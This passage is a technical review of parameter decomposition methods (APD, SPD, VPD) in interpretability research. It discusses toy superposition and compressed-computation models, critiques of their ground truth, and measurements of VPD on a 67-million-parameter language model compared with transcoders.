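for any two unit vectors $p$ and $q$ at right angles. The term $pp^\top$ passes on the part of the hidden vector that lies along $p$, and $qq^\top$ passes on the part along $q$. If $p$ points along column 1, feature 1 needs only $pp^\top$. But the other four columns are at 72° or 144° to it, so each has a part along both directions and needs both subcomponents. With subcomponents that aren't at right angles, one can do slightly better and arrange for two of the five features to need only one each. The average for inputs with one feature is then 1.6 instead of 2, and no choice of two subcomponents can bring it down to 1.

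Five full-strength pieces, one for each direction of the pentagon, sum to 2.5 times the identity. Splitting the identity this way would look sparser, but the previous section's objection to narrow components applies.

Minimality means using as few active components as the computation allows, and a step that applies to every input belongs in the explanation of every input. A decomposition that reported less activity here would score better on sparsity but describe the network less accurately. With the identity in place, an input with one active feature usually needs three of the seven subcomponents, compared with one of five before. In the larger model, an input with two active features needs about twelve of fifty, about ten of which belong to the identity. A raw count of active subcomponents can therefore reflect the computation shared across inputs more than the particular input.

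The individual subcomponents of the identity also have no particular meaning. Rotating $p$ and $q$ together gives another pair with the same sum $pp^\top + qq^\top$, and hardly anything in the loss favours one pair over another. The sensible unit to interpret is the whole rank-two matrix, which one obtains by grouping subcomponents that are active together.

This works because the identity is a single mechanism. If a layer contained several mechanisms that were all in constant use, a method based on sparse use would have little basis for separating them. A commenter on the VPD researchers' forum post announcing their method makes this point, and adds that the problem becomes much more manageable when the circuits aren't all in use nearly all the time.

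Some parts of trained language models do seem to be in almost constant use. In one attention layer decomposed with VPD, two subcomponents were active on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens. They seem to direct attention to recent tokens, which is useful almost everywhere. VPD's frequency penalty discourages constant use, but it didn't eliminate these two.

APD failed on the identity models, even though Braun and colleagues had used a very similar thought experiment to argue for the method in the APD paper. They imagined a layer that applies a linear map in $d$ dimensions, and reasoned that APD's losses would be lowest with a single $d$-dimensional component, however many more were available. APD's components can have any rank, so one of them could have held the whole identity. Bushnaq and colleagues found these models "unmanageably difficult" to decompose correctly with APD. They don't diagnose this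 particular failure, but training can fail to find a loss's minimum even when that minimum is the right decomposition.

### How hard the test is

The superposition models are a fair test of whether training can find a decomposition that satisfies the criteria, but a weaker test of the criteria themselves. Nobody built the five mechanisms into the network by hand. Braun and colleagues call the columns "reasonable candidates" for the true mechanisms because they sum to $W$, have rank one and are needed only one at a time. The losses reward these same properties, so the match is little evidence that mechanisms should have them.

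Knowing the correct decomposition also helps with tuning. After each run, the researchers could compare the components with the columns of $W$ and change the settings if the two didn't match. APD needed a special source of attributions for the smallest model, and SPD's importance coefficient was thirty times higher for the small models than for the large ones. On a network with unknown mechanisms, a high loss would reveal some bad decompositions, but a wrong decomposition with a low loss would be much harder to notice. SPD's stability across random seeds makes this less worrying, though it doesn't show that someone could have chosen the settings without knowing the correct decomposition.

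Sparse data also make the problem easier. In the five-feature model, 90% of nonzero inputs contain just one feature, so the model usually uses its mechanisms one at a time during training. The forty-feature model is harder to decompose, so SPD's perfect recovery of its directions is stronger evidence, although an average input still has only two active features.

The geometry may be unusually regular. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) says that the regular shapes seem in some ways "too elegant to be true" and are probably at least partly peculiar to the toy model. In a less regular arrangement, some pairs of columns would be less than 72° apart and interfere more, and a single bias might not suppress all the interference.

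Neither score measures how well a method separates a mechanism from the interference around it. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) lists this as a gap in the evidence for parameter decomposition as a whole, since no one has tested the separation on a network with a known interference component. The pentagon would be a natural first test because its interference is easy to calculate. One could check whether the subcomponents a method marks as active on features 1 and 3 include column 2.

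Perhaps the most important limitation is that the mechanisms share no weights. The features overlap in the two-dimensional hidden space, but each of the ten numbers in $W$ belongs to exactly one column, so someone who suspected the answer could produce the ideal decomposition by cutting the matrix into columns. Chrisman and colleagues think it highly unlikely that circuits in real networks separate this way, because a network whose circuits had to be at right angles in parameter space could hold far fewer of them. They therefore trained the same architecture to output mixtures of its inputs, so that different circuits had to use the same weights.

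## Experiments on compressed computation and mechanisms spread over layers

In the superposition models, each feature had its own column of weights. Braun and colleagues also designed a harder test for the APD paper, in which a hundred features have to share fifty neurons. They call it compressed computation because the network is supposed to compute more nonlinear functions than it has neurons.

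### A hundred functions and fifty neurons

The network is the 100-feature one from the section on APD. Each input is zero 99% of the time and otherwise takes a random value between −1 and 1. The correct output for each input is

$$y_i=x_i+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$$

so 1 becomes 2, while −1 stays −1. A fixed random matrix $W_E$ first maps the inputs into a space of 1,000 dimensions, where each input has its own direction of length one. These directions are nearly at right angles to each other. Fifty ReLU neurons read from this space through a matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ and write back to it through $W_{\text{out}}$. The network adds what they write to what was already there, which is called a residual connection, and $W_U=W_E^\top$ turns the total back into 100 outputs.

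The residual connection already carries $x_i$ to the output, so the neurons only have to supply $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$. APD and SPD decompose $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ but not the fixed matrices.

A naive network would give one neuron to each of fifty inputs and ignore the other fifty. Ignoring an active input produces an average squared error of 1/6, since the input is positive half the time and $x^2$ averages 1/3. The naive network ignores half of the 100 inputs, so its average error is 1/12, or about 0.083, per active input. The trained network had a lower error and used several neurons for each function. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore expected $W_{\text{in}}$ to split into 100 subcomponents, one per function, each connected to many neurons.

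### Neuron contributions

$W_E$ scatters every feature over 1,000 dimensions, so no single column of $W_{\text{in}}$ belongs to a feature. Instead of comparing columns, both papers compare "neuron contributions". For feature $i$ these are fifty numbers, one per neuron:

$$(W_{U[i,:]}\,W_{\text{out}})\odot(W_{\text{in}}\,W_{E[:,i]})$$

The left factor is how strongly each neuron affects output $i$, the right factor is how strongly it reads feature $i$, and $\odot$ multiplies them neuron by neuron. For example, a neuron that reads the feature with strength 0.5 and affects the output with strength 0.6 contributes 0.3. To test a decomposition, the researchers recompute these contributions from the component that best matches the feature.

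For each of the 100 features, both methods found a component that used the same neurons as the target model. APD's contributions were visibly too small, while SPD's were close to the correct values. The measurements differ slightly, though. For APD, Braun and colleagues used one component's share of both matrices, so a component 10% too small in each would score $0.9\times0.9=0.81$. For SPD, Bushnaq and colleagues combined one subcomponent of $W_{\text{in}}$ with the sum of all the subcomponents of $W_{\text{out}}$. Shrinkage could then count only once, and the score doesn't measure whether SPD divided $W_{\text{out}}$ correctly. Neuron contributions also omit a feature's effects on the other 99 outputs.

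Braun and colleagues also ran an ablation test. In each of 10,000 trials with only input 42 active, they switched off a random half of APD's components. The output barely changed if the component for feature 42 stayed on. On ordinary training data the results were less clean, and the errors formed two clusters. Some components partly served a second feature, so switching them off increased the error whenever that feature was active. The test is fairly demanding because APD's losses don't train for this kind of robustness.

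### The disagreement over the output matrix

APD divided $W_{\text{out}}$ into about 100 pieces, roughly one per feature. SPD found 50 subcomponents, many of which became active whenever a single feature was active. Bushnaq and colleagues interpret these as one component of rank 50, which is the whole matrix. They believe APD's decomposition was wrong and attribute the error to a poor choice of $k$, the preset number of active components.

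They also say that they hadn't known beforehand which answer to expect. This makes $W_{\text{out}}$ an odd case among toy models with "known" mechanisms, because SPD's own result settled what the mechanism was supposed to be. Their other arguments are that SPD reconstructs the computation more cleanly, without components that half-serve a second feature, and that its answer fits a theory of computation in superposition that was then unpublished. (SPD had 100 subcomponents available for each matrix, so its use of only 50 in $W_{\text{out}}$ is more informative than its use of all 100 in $W_{\text{in}}$.)

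A simpler argument supports SPD. Suppose two features share one neuron, either feature sets it to 1, and the neuron writes 0.5 to each of two outputs. The correct output for feature 1 is then $(0.5,\,0.5)$, including the leak into output 2.

| Division of the output weights | Sum of the pieces | Output for feature 1 from its own piece |
|---|---|---|
| One shared piece | $(0.5,\,0.5)$ | $(0.5,\,0.5)$ |
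| A full copy for each feature | $(1,\,1)$ | $(0.5,\,0.5)$ |
| A half copy for each feature | $(0.5,\,0.5)$ | $(0.25,\,0.25)$ |
| One piece for each output | $(0.5,\,0.5)$ | $(0.5,\,0)$ |

Only the shared piece gets both columns right. Dividing the weights by feature has to sacrifice either parameter faithfulness or output reconstruction.

The 50 neurons can only change the 100 outputs within a 50-dimensional subspace, so on average at least half of the squared response to a single feature must fall on the other 99 outputs. In the superposition model, a final ReLU removed such leaks, but here no ReLU follows $W_{\text{out}}$. The input matrix doesn't have this limit because its input has 1,000 dimensions, so a subcomponent can respond to one feature's direction and not at all to the other 99.

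APD could partly avoid this because its components can have higher ranks and its spare components can hold whatever is left over, but that would still be an awkward way to divide the matrix.

### How a tidy answer can be wrong

The correct APD decomposition would have 101 components, with one per feature for $W_{\text{in}}$ and one for all of $W_{\text{out}}$. An input with one active feature would then need two components. If $k$ allows only one, the feature's component must also supply the output weights. The faithfulness loss prevents all hundred components from each containing a full copy of $W_{\text{out}}$, so each tends to contain the part that its own feature uses most. The result is one component per feature, each covering both matrices. If a researcher had chosen $k$ by assuming this one-to-one match, the result would seem to confirm the assumption even though it is wrong.

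It is harder to say whether this happened. On average one feature is active per input, and 63% of inputs have at least one. If every active feature needs its own component, the correct decomposition uses $1+0.63=1.63$ components per input, more than the 1.28 that Braun and colleagues allowed. But an active feature with a negative value has a ReLU of zero, and if it leaves nearly all the neurons off, as it may, it hardly needs a component. Counting only features with positive values gives about $0.5+0.39=0.89$, which is below 1.28.

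APD's simplicity loss may also have caused the split in $W_{\text{out}}$. It would penalize all fifty singular values of $W_{\text{out}}$ whenever the shared component was active, while a component for one feature could have a single singular value. The choice of $k$ is therefore a plausible but unproven cause, as nobody has reported rerunning APD with a higher $k$ to see whether the output matrix stays whole.

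### Changing the importance coefficient

SPD can also produce the wrong decomposition if its importance coefficient is badly set. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the one-layer network with several values of the coefficient. After each run, they set each input in turn to 0.75, kept the rest at zero, and recorded the causal importance of every subcomponent.

| Coefficient | $W_{\text{in}}$ | $W_{\text{out}}$ |
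|---|---|---|
| Too low | Several subcomponents important for the same feature | Not the main problem |
| About right | One subcomponent per feature | 50 subcomponents, active together |
| Too high | One main subcomponent per feature, with importance far below 1 | About 100 subcomponents, roughly one per feature |

When the coefficient is low, the penalty is too weak to switch off subcomponents with tiny effects. The experiments used $p=2$, so by the formula in the section on SPD, a coefficient a hundred times lower gives the same importance to an effect a tenth as large. Leaving these subcomponents on does not harm the output or the sum of the weights. The only sign is a longer list of active subcomponents, and a researcher can tell that it is too long only by knowing how many features there are.

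A coefficient that is too high does more visible damage. Even necessary subcomponents then run at reduced strength, and both reconstruction losses rise.

The hundred pieces of $W_{\text{out}}$ look much like APD's solution. Keeping fifty subcomponents on for every feature incurs a large sparsity penalty, and if that penalty is weighted heavily enough, using a less accurate piece for each feature gives a lower total loss. However, the VPD researchers attribute this splitting to SPD's slightly negative masks (see the section on SPD), so the resemblance is only weak evidence that too much pressure for sparsity led APD to the wrong decomposition.

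### Functions spread over two and three layers

Real networks may spread one mechanism over several layers. To imitate this, Braun and colleagues kept the task the same but divided the fifty neurons between two layers of 25, each with its own input and output matrix and residual connection. Most APD components held a function's weights from both layers, but more of them represented two features than in the one-layer network.

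Bushnaq and colleagues used SPD to decompose this network and another with 102 inputs and three layers of 17 neurons each. In both, each subcomponent of an input matrix was important for just one feature. SPD again used only as many subcomponents for the output matrices as there were neurons, 50 in the two-layer network and 51 in the three-layer one, and these were active together across all the layers. This time SPD had 400 and 500 subcomponents available per matrix, respectively, so the number available did not determine these counts.

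In the two-layer result, the subcomponents' neuron contributions tend to be slightly too large compared with the target model's, the opposite of APD's shrinkage. SPD's random masks favour slightly oversized weights, but that doesn't explain this on its own, because they do so in every network and the one-layer and three-layer results show no such skew. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know the cause and suggest that the settings may have been suboptimal. If the subcomponents still add up to the original weights, other subcomponents must be subtracting the excess, and ablating those would make the output too large.

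Unlike the superposition results, those for the deeper networks also vary with the random seed, which the researchers think may be due to unlucky starting values. The settings needed some adjustment too:

| | One layer | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance coefficient | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.000005 |
| Learning rate | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Training steps | 30,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 |
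| Hidden neurons in each predicting network | 16 | 16 | 128 |

(The three-layer run had converged by about 70,000 steps.) This is modest tuning by APD's standards. But seed sensitivity in a network with 51 neurons is a concern for larger networks, where researchers can't compare each run with the expected answer.

### Grouping changes the count

Someone has to decide which of SPD's subcomponents to group into components that span several layers. This was easy in these experiments because subcomponents in different layers that respond to the same input, such as input 7, obviously belong together.

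The grouping makes an enormous difference to the number of active components. If each feature has one subcomponent in every input matrix and uses all the output subcomponents, the counts are:

| Target model | Subcomponents in use | Active for one feature | Components after grouping | Active for one feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 150 | 51 | 101 | 2 |
| Two layers | 250 | 52 | 101 | 2 |
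| Three layers | 357 | 54 | 103 | 2 |

Grouping changes neither the weights nor the computation. Raw counts make SPD's decomposition of the one-layer network look far less minimal than APD's, which had an average of 1.28 active components, because they compare SPD's rank-one pieces with APD's whole components.

The description length from the first section is a fairer way to compare the two counts. Naming 51 subcomponents out of 150 takes 369 bits, while naming two components out of 101 takes 13. Recording their effects takes $51\alpha$ bits in both cases, because grouping doesn't change the total rank.

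For networks whose true mechanisms aren't known, the VPD report introduces an explicit clustering step. Braun and colleagues rarely used it, because they usually found single subcomponents interpretable enough. One group they describe combines a subcomponent from one attention layer with two from the next, and all three are important mainly on opening angle brackets.

Mayner's *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms* describes an experiment on how best to measure which subcomponents belong together. This source warrants some caution because it is an undated page on Goodfire's website with no sign of outside review, and it expands the V in VPD as "variational" instead of "adversarial". In its favor, its main result contradicts the prediction Mayner registered in advance, and it also reports the winning measure's failures.

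Mayner compared ten measures for grouping subcomponents on 20 decompositions of the one-, two- and three-layer networks, 15 made with SPD and five with VPD. The score was the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect grouping and about 0 for a random one. Grouping subcomponents whose importances rise and fall together scored 0.99. Fisher cosine, which uses gradients to compare subcomponents' effects on the output, scored −0.01, although Mayner had expected it to score highest.

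This isn't surprising for these networks, because the correct groups consist of subcomponents that serve the same feature and so are bound to be active together. When Mayner reduced importances to on or off, a cut-off of 0.1 scored 0.98 and a cut-off of 0.01 only 0.76, so even here the grouping depended on what counted as active. On another set of 27 artificial decompositions, co-activation did no better than chance, while Fisher cosine scored 0.36. Mayner also tested 1,024 groups on the 67-million-parameter language model, where grouping by co-activation preserved the model's predictions better than grouping by the gradient-based measures. Mayner doesn't claim that co-activation is always best, and since the evidence comes from one unreviewed page, co-activation is at most a reasonable default.

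### Does the network really compute a hundred functions?

All of this assumes that the target model computes a hundred ReLU functions with fifty neurons. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* that it probably doesn't. One of them, Stefan Heimersheim, also co-wrote the APD paper.

Their argument starts from the residual connection. The 100 directions in $W_E$ are only nearly at right angles, so the connection doesn't return exactly $x$. It returns $W_E^\top W_E\,x=(I-M)\,x$, where $M$ is a matrix of small errors that mix the inputs. To reach the target $x+\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, the neurons therefore have to produce

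$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+Mx$$

A typical off-diagonal entry of $M$ is only about $1/\sqrt{1000}$, or 0.03, but each input has 99 of them, and their squares add up to about 0.1.

Bhagat and colleagues trained a simpler network directly on $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+Mx$, reproduced the original results, and then varied the mixing matrix $M$. With $M=0$, the network no longer beat the naive error of 0.083 on sparse inputs. With random $M$, its advantage grew as the entries increased to about 0.03 in size, then declined. To test whether a useful solution exists without mixing but is hard to find, they trained a network with mixing and then continued training it on clean data. Its error immediately returned to the naive level.

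The subspace argument from the output-matrix discussion explains the result at $M=0$. With one positive input active, the ideal response is $x_i$ in place $i$ and zero elsewhere. On average, at least half of the squared length of these targets lies outside any 50-dimensional subspace, so the average error can't be below half of 1/6, which is exactly the naive network's error. Mixing makes the target larger in some directions than in others, so fifty neurons can do better by covering the directions where it is largest. This fits Bhagat and colleagues' finding that the neurons read and write mostly within the 50 leading directions of the mixing matrix.

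They haven't fully reverse-engineered the trained network. A hand-built network based only on $M$ had a lower error than the naive solution in some cases but didn't match the trained network. Still, the experiments with $M=0$ are strong evidence that the original advantage came from the mixing.

This weakens the claimed ground truth but doesn't make the decompositions useless. A subcomponent of $W_{\text{in}}$ that reads feature 7 is unnecessary whenever feature 7 is absent, whether the neurons compute separate ReLUs, mix inputs, or do both. SPD's 100 input subcomponents are therefore still a sensible way to divide the weights. But the result can't show that SPD separated 100 compressed ReLU computations, since the network may never have performed them. Neuron contributions would not reveal whether it did, because mixing sends feature $i$ to the other outputs, and neuron contributions ignore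 those outputs. Bushnaq and colleagues cite an earlier version of the objection in a footnote but still describe the mechanisms as known.

In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) made a better test network by removing the residual connection and training on the fourth power of the error instead of the square. Suppose a naive network has an error of 1 on half the features, while another has an error of 0.5 on every feature plus leaks of 0.05 into each of the other 99 outputs. Per feature, the squared errors add up to about 0.5 for both networks. The fourth powers add up to 0.5 for the naive network and 0.06 for the other, so minimizing the fourth-power loss favors spreading the error across features.

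The trained network handled all 100 features about equally well, and the naive solution's fourth-power loss was about 28 times higher. Each feature activates its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to ten to twelve of these sets. When the researchers moved one feature's activation values onto another feature's neurons, the strongest output was always the second feature's. The output matrix is close to a scaled pseudoinverse of the input matrix, so it approximately undoes the encoding.

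*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* concludes that knowing a network beats a baseline loss isn't enough to identify its mechanism without checking how the network does so. Here the researchers did check, without using parameter decomposition, so the network would be a much fairer test of that method. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to try APD and SPD on the network but had not reported results as of July 2026.

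## Measurements on a 67-million-parameter language model

Nobody knows the mechanisms of a trained language model, so researchers have no expected decomposition to compare with their results. They can still count how many subcomponents are active on each token and measure how much worse the model predicts text when the inactive ones are removed.

### From a toy transformer to GPT-2

Christensen and Smith took an early step towards language models by applying SPD to two transformers. The smaller one has two attention layers with one head each. In each input, a special marker appears once at a random position and again at the end, and the model has to predict the token that followed the first marker. It can do this in two steps. In the first layer, the token after the first marker attends to that marker and so records that it follows one. In the second layer, the final marker attends to that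 token and copies it.

SPD could use up to 100 subcomponents for each of the six matrices it decomposed. It used one in each of five matrices and 11 in the second layer's value matrix, about five of which were active on the token to be copied. The larger number makes sense because the value matrix has to pass on which of 128 possible tokens is being copied, while each subcomponent is a rank-one matrix and can pass on only a single number.

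The average squared difference between the subcomponents' sum and the original weights was $3\times10^{-9}$. With the causal importances used as masks, the KL divergence from the original output was only 0.0001. The attention patterns matched less well, with a divergence of 0.385 in the first layer and 0.002 in the second. The first-layer mismatch may be harmless, because the loss depended only on the prediction at the last token, and most of the first layer's attention has no effect on that prediction. But it shows that closely matching the original output doesn't guarantee that the intermediate steps match.

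The larger transformer was GPT-2 small. The two sentences on which Christensen and Smith decomposed it were "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". They found 96 active subcomponents in total, which they describe as a 99% reduction compared with the whole model. They don't give a reconstruction error for this decomposition, so we can't tell how much accuracy the small number cost. They also warn that an attention layer with no active query or key subcomponents still does something, since it spreads its attention evenly over the tokens. (Braun and colleagues describe this work as a decomposition of a single layer, but Christensen and Smith write of several decomposed layers.)

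Some of the 96 subcomponents had specific effects. Two in the first MLP layer (the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately) were active only on "obe" and "Bryant". Suppressing their directions in the original weights made "basketball" much less likely and had little effect on a set of 100 other facts. However, two sentences are a very small sample of a language model's behavior.

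### How many subcomponents VPD uses

For the VPD report, Braun and colleagues trained their own language model on about 52 billion tokens from the Pile, a large collection of text. The model has four layers, each with four attention matrices and two MLP matrices. They used VPD to decompose all 24 of these matrices but left out the matrix that converts tokens to vectors and back, so the decomposition covers about 28 million of the 67 million parameters.

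VPD started with 38,912 subcomponents. At the end of training, 9,972 were alive, which here means that their average causal importance was above one in a million. An average of 205 had an importance above zero on any one token:

| Layer | Available | Alive | Active per token | Active share of alive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,728 | 3,709 | 44.6 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 9,728 | 848 | 18.9 | 2.2% |
| 2 | 9,728 | 1,943 | 49.5 | 2.5% |
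| 3 | 9,728 | 3,472 | 92.0 | 2.6% |
| Total | 38,912 | 9,972 | 205.0 | 2.1% |

Braun and colleagues recommend comparing the number of active subcomponents with the rank of the original matrices. Each of the 24 matrices here has a rank of at most 768, for a maximum total of 18,432. The 205 rank-one subcomponents active on a typical token are about 1% of that maximum, an average of between eight and nine per matrix.

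Layer 0 has the most alive subcomponents but uses the smallest share of them per token. This may be because its inputs are still close to individual words, so many of its subcomponents could specialise in a few words each. Layer 3 has slightly fewer alive subcomponents than layer 0 but uses about twice as many per token. Layer 1 has by far the fewest alive subcomponents and uses by far the fewest per token.

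In layer 1's attention, only 15 subcomponents of the query matrix are alive, compared with 48 for the key matrix, 226 for the value matrix and 97 for the output matrix. Fifteen rank-one subcomponents have a combined rank of at most 15, while a trained 768-by-768 matrix would normally have a much higher rank. The leftover Δ-component is small, so much of this query matrix is probably in subcomponents that count as dead. These dead subcomponents help the sum match the original weights but hardly ever affect the output. Parameter faithfulness therefore requires VPD to account for a lot of weight that the model seems not to use on ordinary text.

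### How much the predictions suffer

Braun and colleagues measured the decomposed model's cross-entropy loss on new text. This is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so lower is better. They left out the Δ-components and tried several ways of setting the masks. With "rounded" masks, a subcomponent is fully on if its importance is above the cut-off and fully off otherwise.

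| Masks | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Target model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All masks at 1 | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Rounded, cut-off 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Rounded, cut-off 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Importances used as masks | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Rounded, cut-off 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

With all masks at 1, the loss is almost the same as the target model's. This mainly tests parameter faithfulness, because only Δ is missing.

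The row with a cut-off of 0 is the most direct test of minimality. Keeping only the roughly 205 subcomponents that count as active on each token raises the loss by 0.23. Random masks raise it by only 0.13, because they leave each unimportant subcomponent on at half strength on average. The unimportant subcomponents therefore contribute something together, even if each one's effect is tiny. Using the importances as masks is slightly worse than rounding them up, since it also weakens subcomponents that are partly necessary.

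These increases look small in terms of token probabilities but larger in terms of pretraining compute recovered. A loss of 2.71 corresponds to a typical probability of 6.7% for the correct token, and a loss of 3.02 to 4.9%. Pretraining compute recovered is the compute the target model had used when its own loss matched the decomposed model's, divided by the total compute used to train it. A value of 8% means that the decomposed model predicts text no better than the target model did after 8% of its training.

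The two measures differ so much because a language model's loss falls quickly at first and then ever more slowly. The target model trained for 100,000 steps of equal size. Its loss reached 3.02 after about 8,000 steps and 2.84 after about 27,000. The last 73,000 steps lowered the loss by only 0.13, so an increase of 0.13 cancels the benefit of nearly three quarters of the training.

The exact percentages depend on how the target model was trained. It was trained on about 780 tokens per parameter, so its training curve is probably very flat towards the end, and a given rise in loss is equivalent to a larger cut in training compute than it would be for a model with a shorter training run. However, its learning rate was still high after 8,000 steps. A separate run that lowered the learning rate earlier would probably have reached a loss of 3.02 with less compute, which would make the 8% figure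 too high.

Braun and colleagues found only one earlier result to compare with. A sparse autoencoder, a common form of sparse dictionary learning, recovered 10% when it replaced the activations of a single layer of OpenAI's GPT-4. It had 16 million latents, the counterparts of VPD's components. VPD's 8% to 27% for all the layers at once looks good beside this, but I would put little weight on the comparison because, as Braun and colleagues acknowledge, GPT-4 is a vastly larger model with a different training curve.

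### Searching for the worst masks

Braun and colleagues searched for damaging masks using a batch of 128 texts of 512 tokens each. The table gives the KL divergence between the target model's predictions and the masked model's.

| Search steps | Divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of about 8 ($\ln 50{,}277\approx10.8$ minus the target model's own uncertainty, which is about 2.7 if its probabilities are well calibrated). The masked model becomes worse than this uniform model somewhere between 80 and 160 steps, because it gives high probability to the wrong tokens. Setting all 24 matrices to zero gives a divergence of 67.

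After 20 steps, the damage is still moderate. Braun and colleagues note that text generated with these masks is "not *entirely* nonsensical". But longer searches find ways of removing supposedly unimportant subcomponents that ruin the model's predictions. Braun and colleagues say the decomposition is less robust than they would like and suspect it could be made much more robust.

Some of the damage may be specific to this batch rather than caused by systematic defects. Even with the same mask settings for every text, the search adjusts almost 39,000 numbers using only about 65,000 token positions, so it may overfit. Applying the masks to a new batch would help show how much of the damage is systematic.

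### Transcoders

Activation-based methods are the natural competitors if the aim is to predict text well with few active parts. A transcoder is a wide network that approximates one MLP layer while using only a few of its latents on each token. A cross-layer transcoder is similar, but each latent can also contribute directly to the outputs of later layers. Braun and colleagues trained both kinds with 8 to 64 active latents, replaced all four of the target model's MLP layers at once, and measured the increase in loss.

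Counting active parts fairly is difficult, because VPD needs two subcomponents where a transcoder may need one latent. A per-layer latent reads one direction with 768 numbers and writes another with 768, for a total of 1,536. A VPD subcomponent of an MLP matrix has 3,840 numbers, and an MLP layer has two such matrices. Braun and colleagues therefore counted in three ways:

- Active latents or subcomponents per module, where each VPD matrix is its own module.
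- Active parts needed to reconstruct one MLP layer's output, which adjusts for VPD's two matrices and for latents that write to several layers.
- The total number of parameters in the active parts.

VPD increased the loss less than the transcoders did at the same sparsity by all three counts, so the result is unlikely to depend on the choice of unit.

The result may depend on the training, though. VPD was trained to reproduce the model's final output, which is close to what the test measures, while the transcoders were trained to reproduce each layer's activations. Braun and colleagues concede that this is arguably unfair to the transcoders. VPD was also trained on about 13 billion tokens, compared with 500 million for the transcoders. Unlike a transcoder, VPD's importance predictor has access to later tokens, so it can switch off a subcomponent whose information turns out not to be needed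 in the rest of the text.

In an appendix, Braun and colleagues removed the first of these differences by training new transcoders on the final output as well. This raises the question of what each transcoder should receive as input when the earlier layers have also been replaced. It can receive the altered activations, including the errors of the earlier transcoders, or the clean activations from the original model. They trained transcoders both ways and tested each kind both ways. The increases in loss for the per-layer transcoders and VPD were:

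| Method | Tested on altered inputs | Tested on clean inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on altered inputs | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| Transcoders trained on clean inputs | 2.9 to 3.5 | 0.18 at best |
| VPD, cut-off 0 | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

VPD no longer has the lowest loss at every level of sparsity. With 16 active latents, loss rose by about 0.23 for transcoders trained and tested on clean inputs, compared with about 0.42 for VPD. But these transcoders do badly in the test they weren't trained for, and the cross-layer transcoders show the same pattern. Apparently they learn to compensate for the particular errors that occur in training, which improves the output without copying what the original layers do. A faithful copy of a layer should work on any input it receives, so Braun and colleagues regard VPD's higher loss in matched tests as an expected consequence of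 faithfulness.

This argument is reasonable, but VPD's stability is not entirely a strength. Another test replaced only one MLP layer at a time. Transcoders trained for this raised the loss by 0.13 to 0.19, while VPD again raised it by 0.32 to 0.42. One would expect replacing one layer to do much less damage than replacing four. It is also odd that masking only the MLP matrices raised the loss by at least 0.32, since masking all 24 matrices with the same cut-off raised it by 0.23 in the earlier table. The two evaluations may have used different data or settings, so comparing their numbers directly seems unwise.

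### More capacity

To test whether VPD avoids feature splitting, Braun and colleagues repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many subcomponents (about 19,000 to 156,000). The number of alive subcomponents stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000, and sparsity and reconstruction stayed about the same. In the transcoders, by contrast, the number of latents in use grew almost in proportion to dictionary size.

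Another test compared the output directions of latents in smaller and larger transcoder dictionaries to see whether the additional latents were new or just variants of old ones. A pair counted as a match if its cosine similarity was above 0.5. Many latents in one transcoder had several matches in another, which suggests splitting. VPD's subcomponents showed much less of this.

(The main run had 9,972 alive subcomponents, but the capacity test has a different definition of alive: active at least once per million tokens. If any importance above zero counted as active, this definition should give at least as many, because an average importance above one in a million requires some activity on at least one token in a million. The capacity test presumably had a higher cut-off for activity or included only some of the matrices.)

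The result is good evidence that VPD doesn't use spare capacity to split its subcomponents further, but it doesn't show that 7,000 is the right number. All four runs had spare capacity, since even the smallest had almost three times as many subcomponents as it used, and all four balanced reconstruction against the same kinds of penalties. A different balance might give an equally stable number that is higher or lower.

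### Interpretability and editing

Having few active subcomponents is useful only if people can understand them. Braun and colleagues tested whether the subcomponents are understandable with intruder detection, in which a language model is given several pieces of text that activate a subcomponent and has to find the one added text that doesn't. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

Ignoring importances below 0.1 greatly improved VPD's scores. With that cut-off, its subcomponents scored about as well as the latents of transcoders trained layer by layer, and better than those of transcoders trained on the final output. Braun and colleagues justify the cut-off by noting that it raises the loss only from 2.94 to 2.95. If they are right, many of the small importances are noise, and the count of 205 active subcomponents per token includes some of that noise.

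They also tried editing the model. One subcomponent in layer 2 is active on punctuation that begins an emoticon, such as the colon in a smiley. They changed the direction it writes so that the model would complete every emoticon with the letter "o", as in a surprised face. The edit worked but had some side effects on other predictions.

For comparison with the manual edit, Braun and colleagues trained LoRA adapters, which are small low-rank changes to a weight matrix, to do the same thing. An adapter trained on 947 examples balanced the intended effect and side effects better than the manual edit. One trained on only ten examples did better on text near emoticons but worse on text in general. They say they cherry-picked this task because the model had a few subcomponents devoted to emoticons. The result therefore shows that such edits are possible, but not how often they would work.

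### Larger models

VPD requires a lot of compute even for a model this small. Training the transformer that predicts the importances took about twice as much compute as training the target model, using the common estimate that training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens. This comparison excludes the compute used to run the masked model.

In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) tried VPD on larger models as a baseline for a rival method. They decomposed one matrix in each of GPT-2 small, Google's Gemma-2-2B (about 2 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen-3-8B (about 8 billion).

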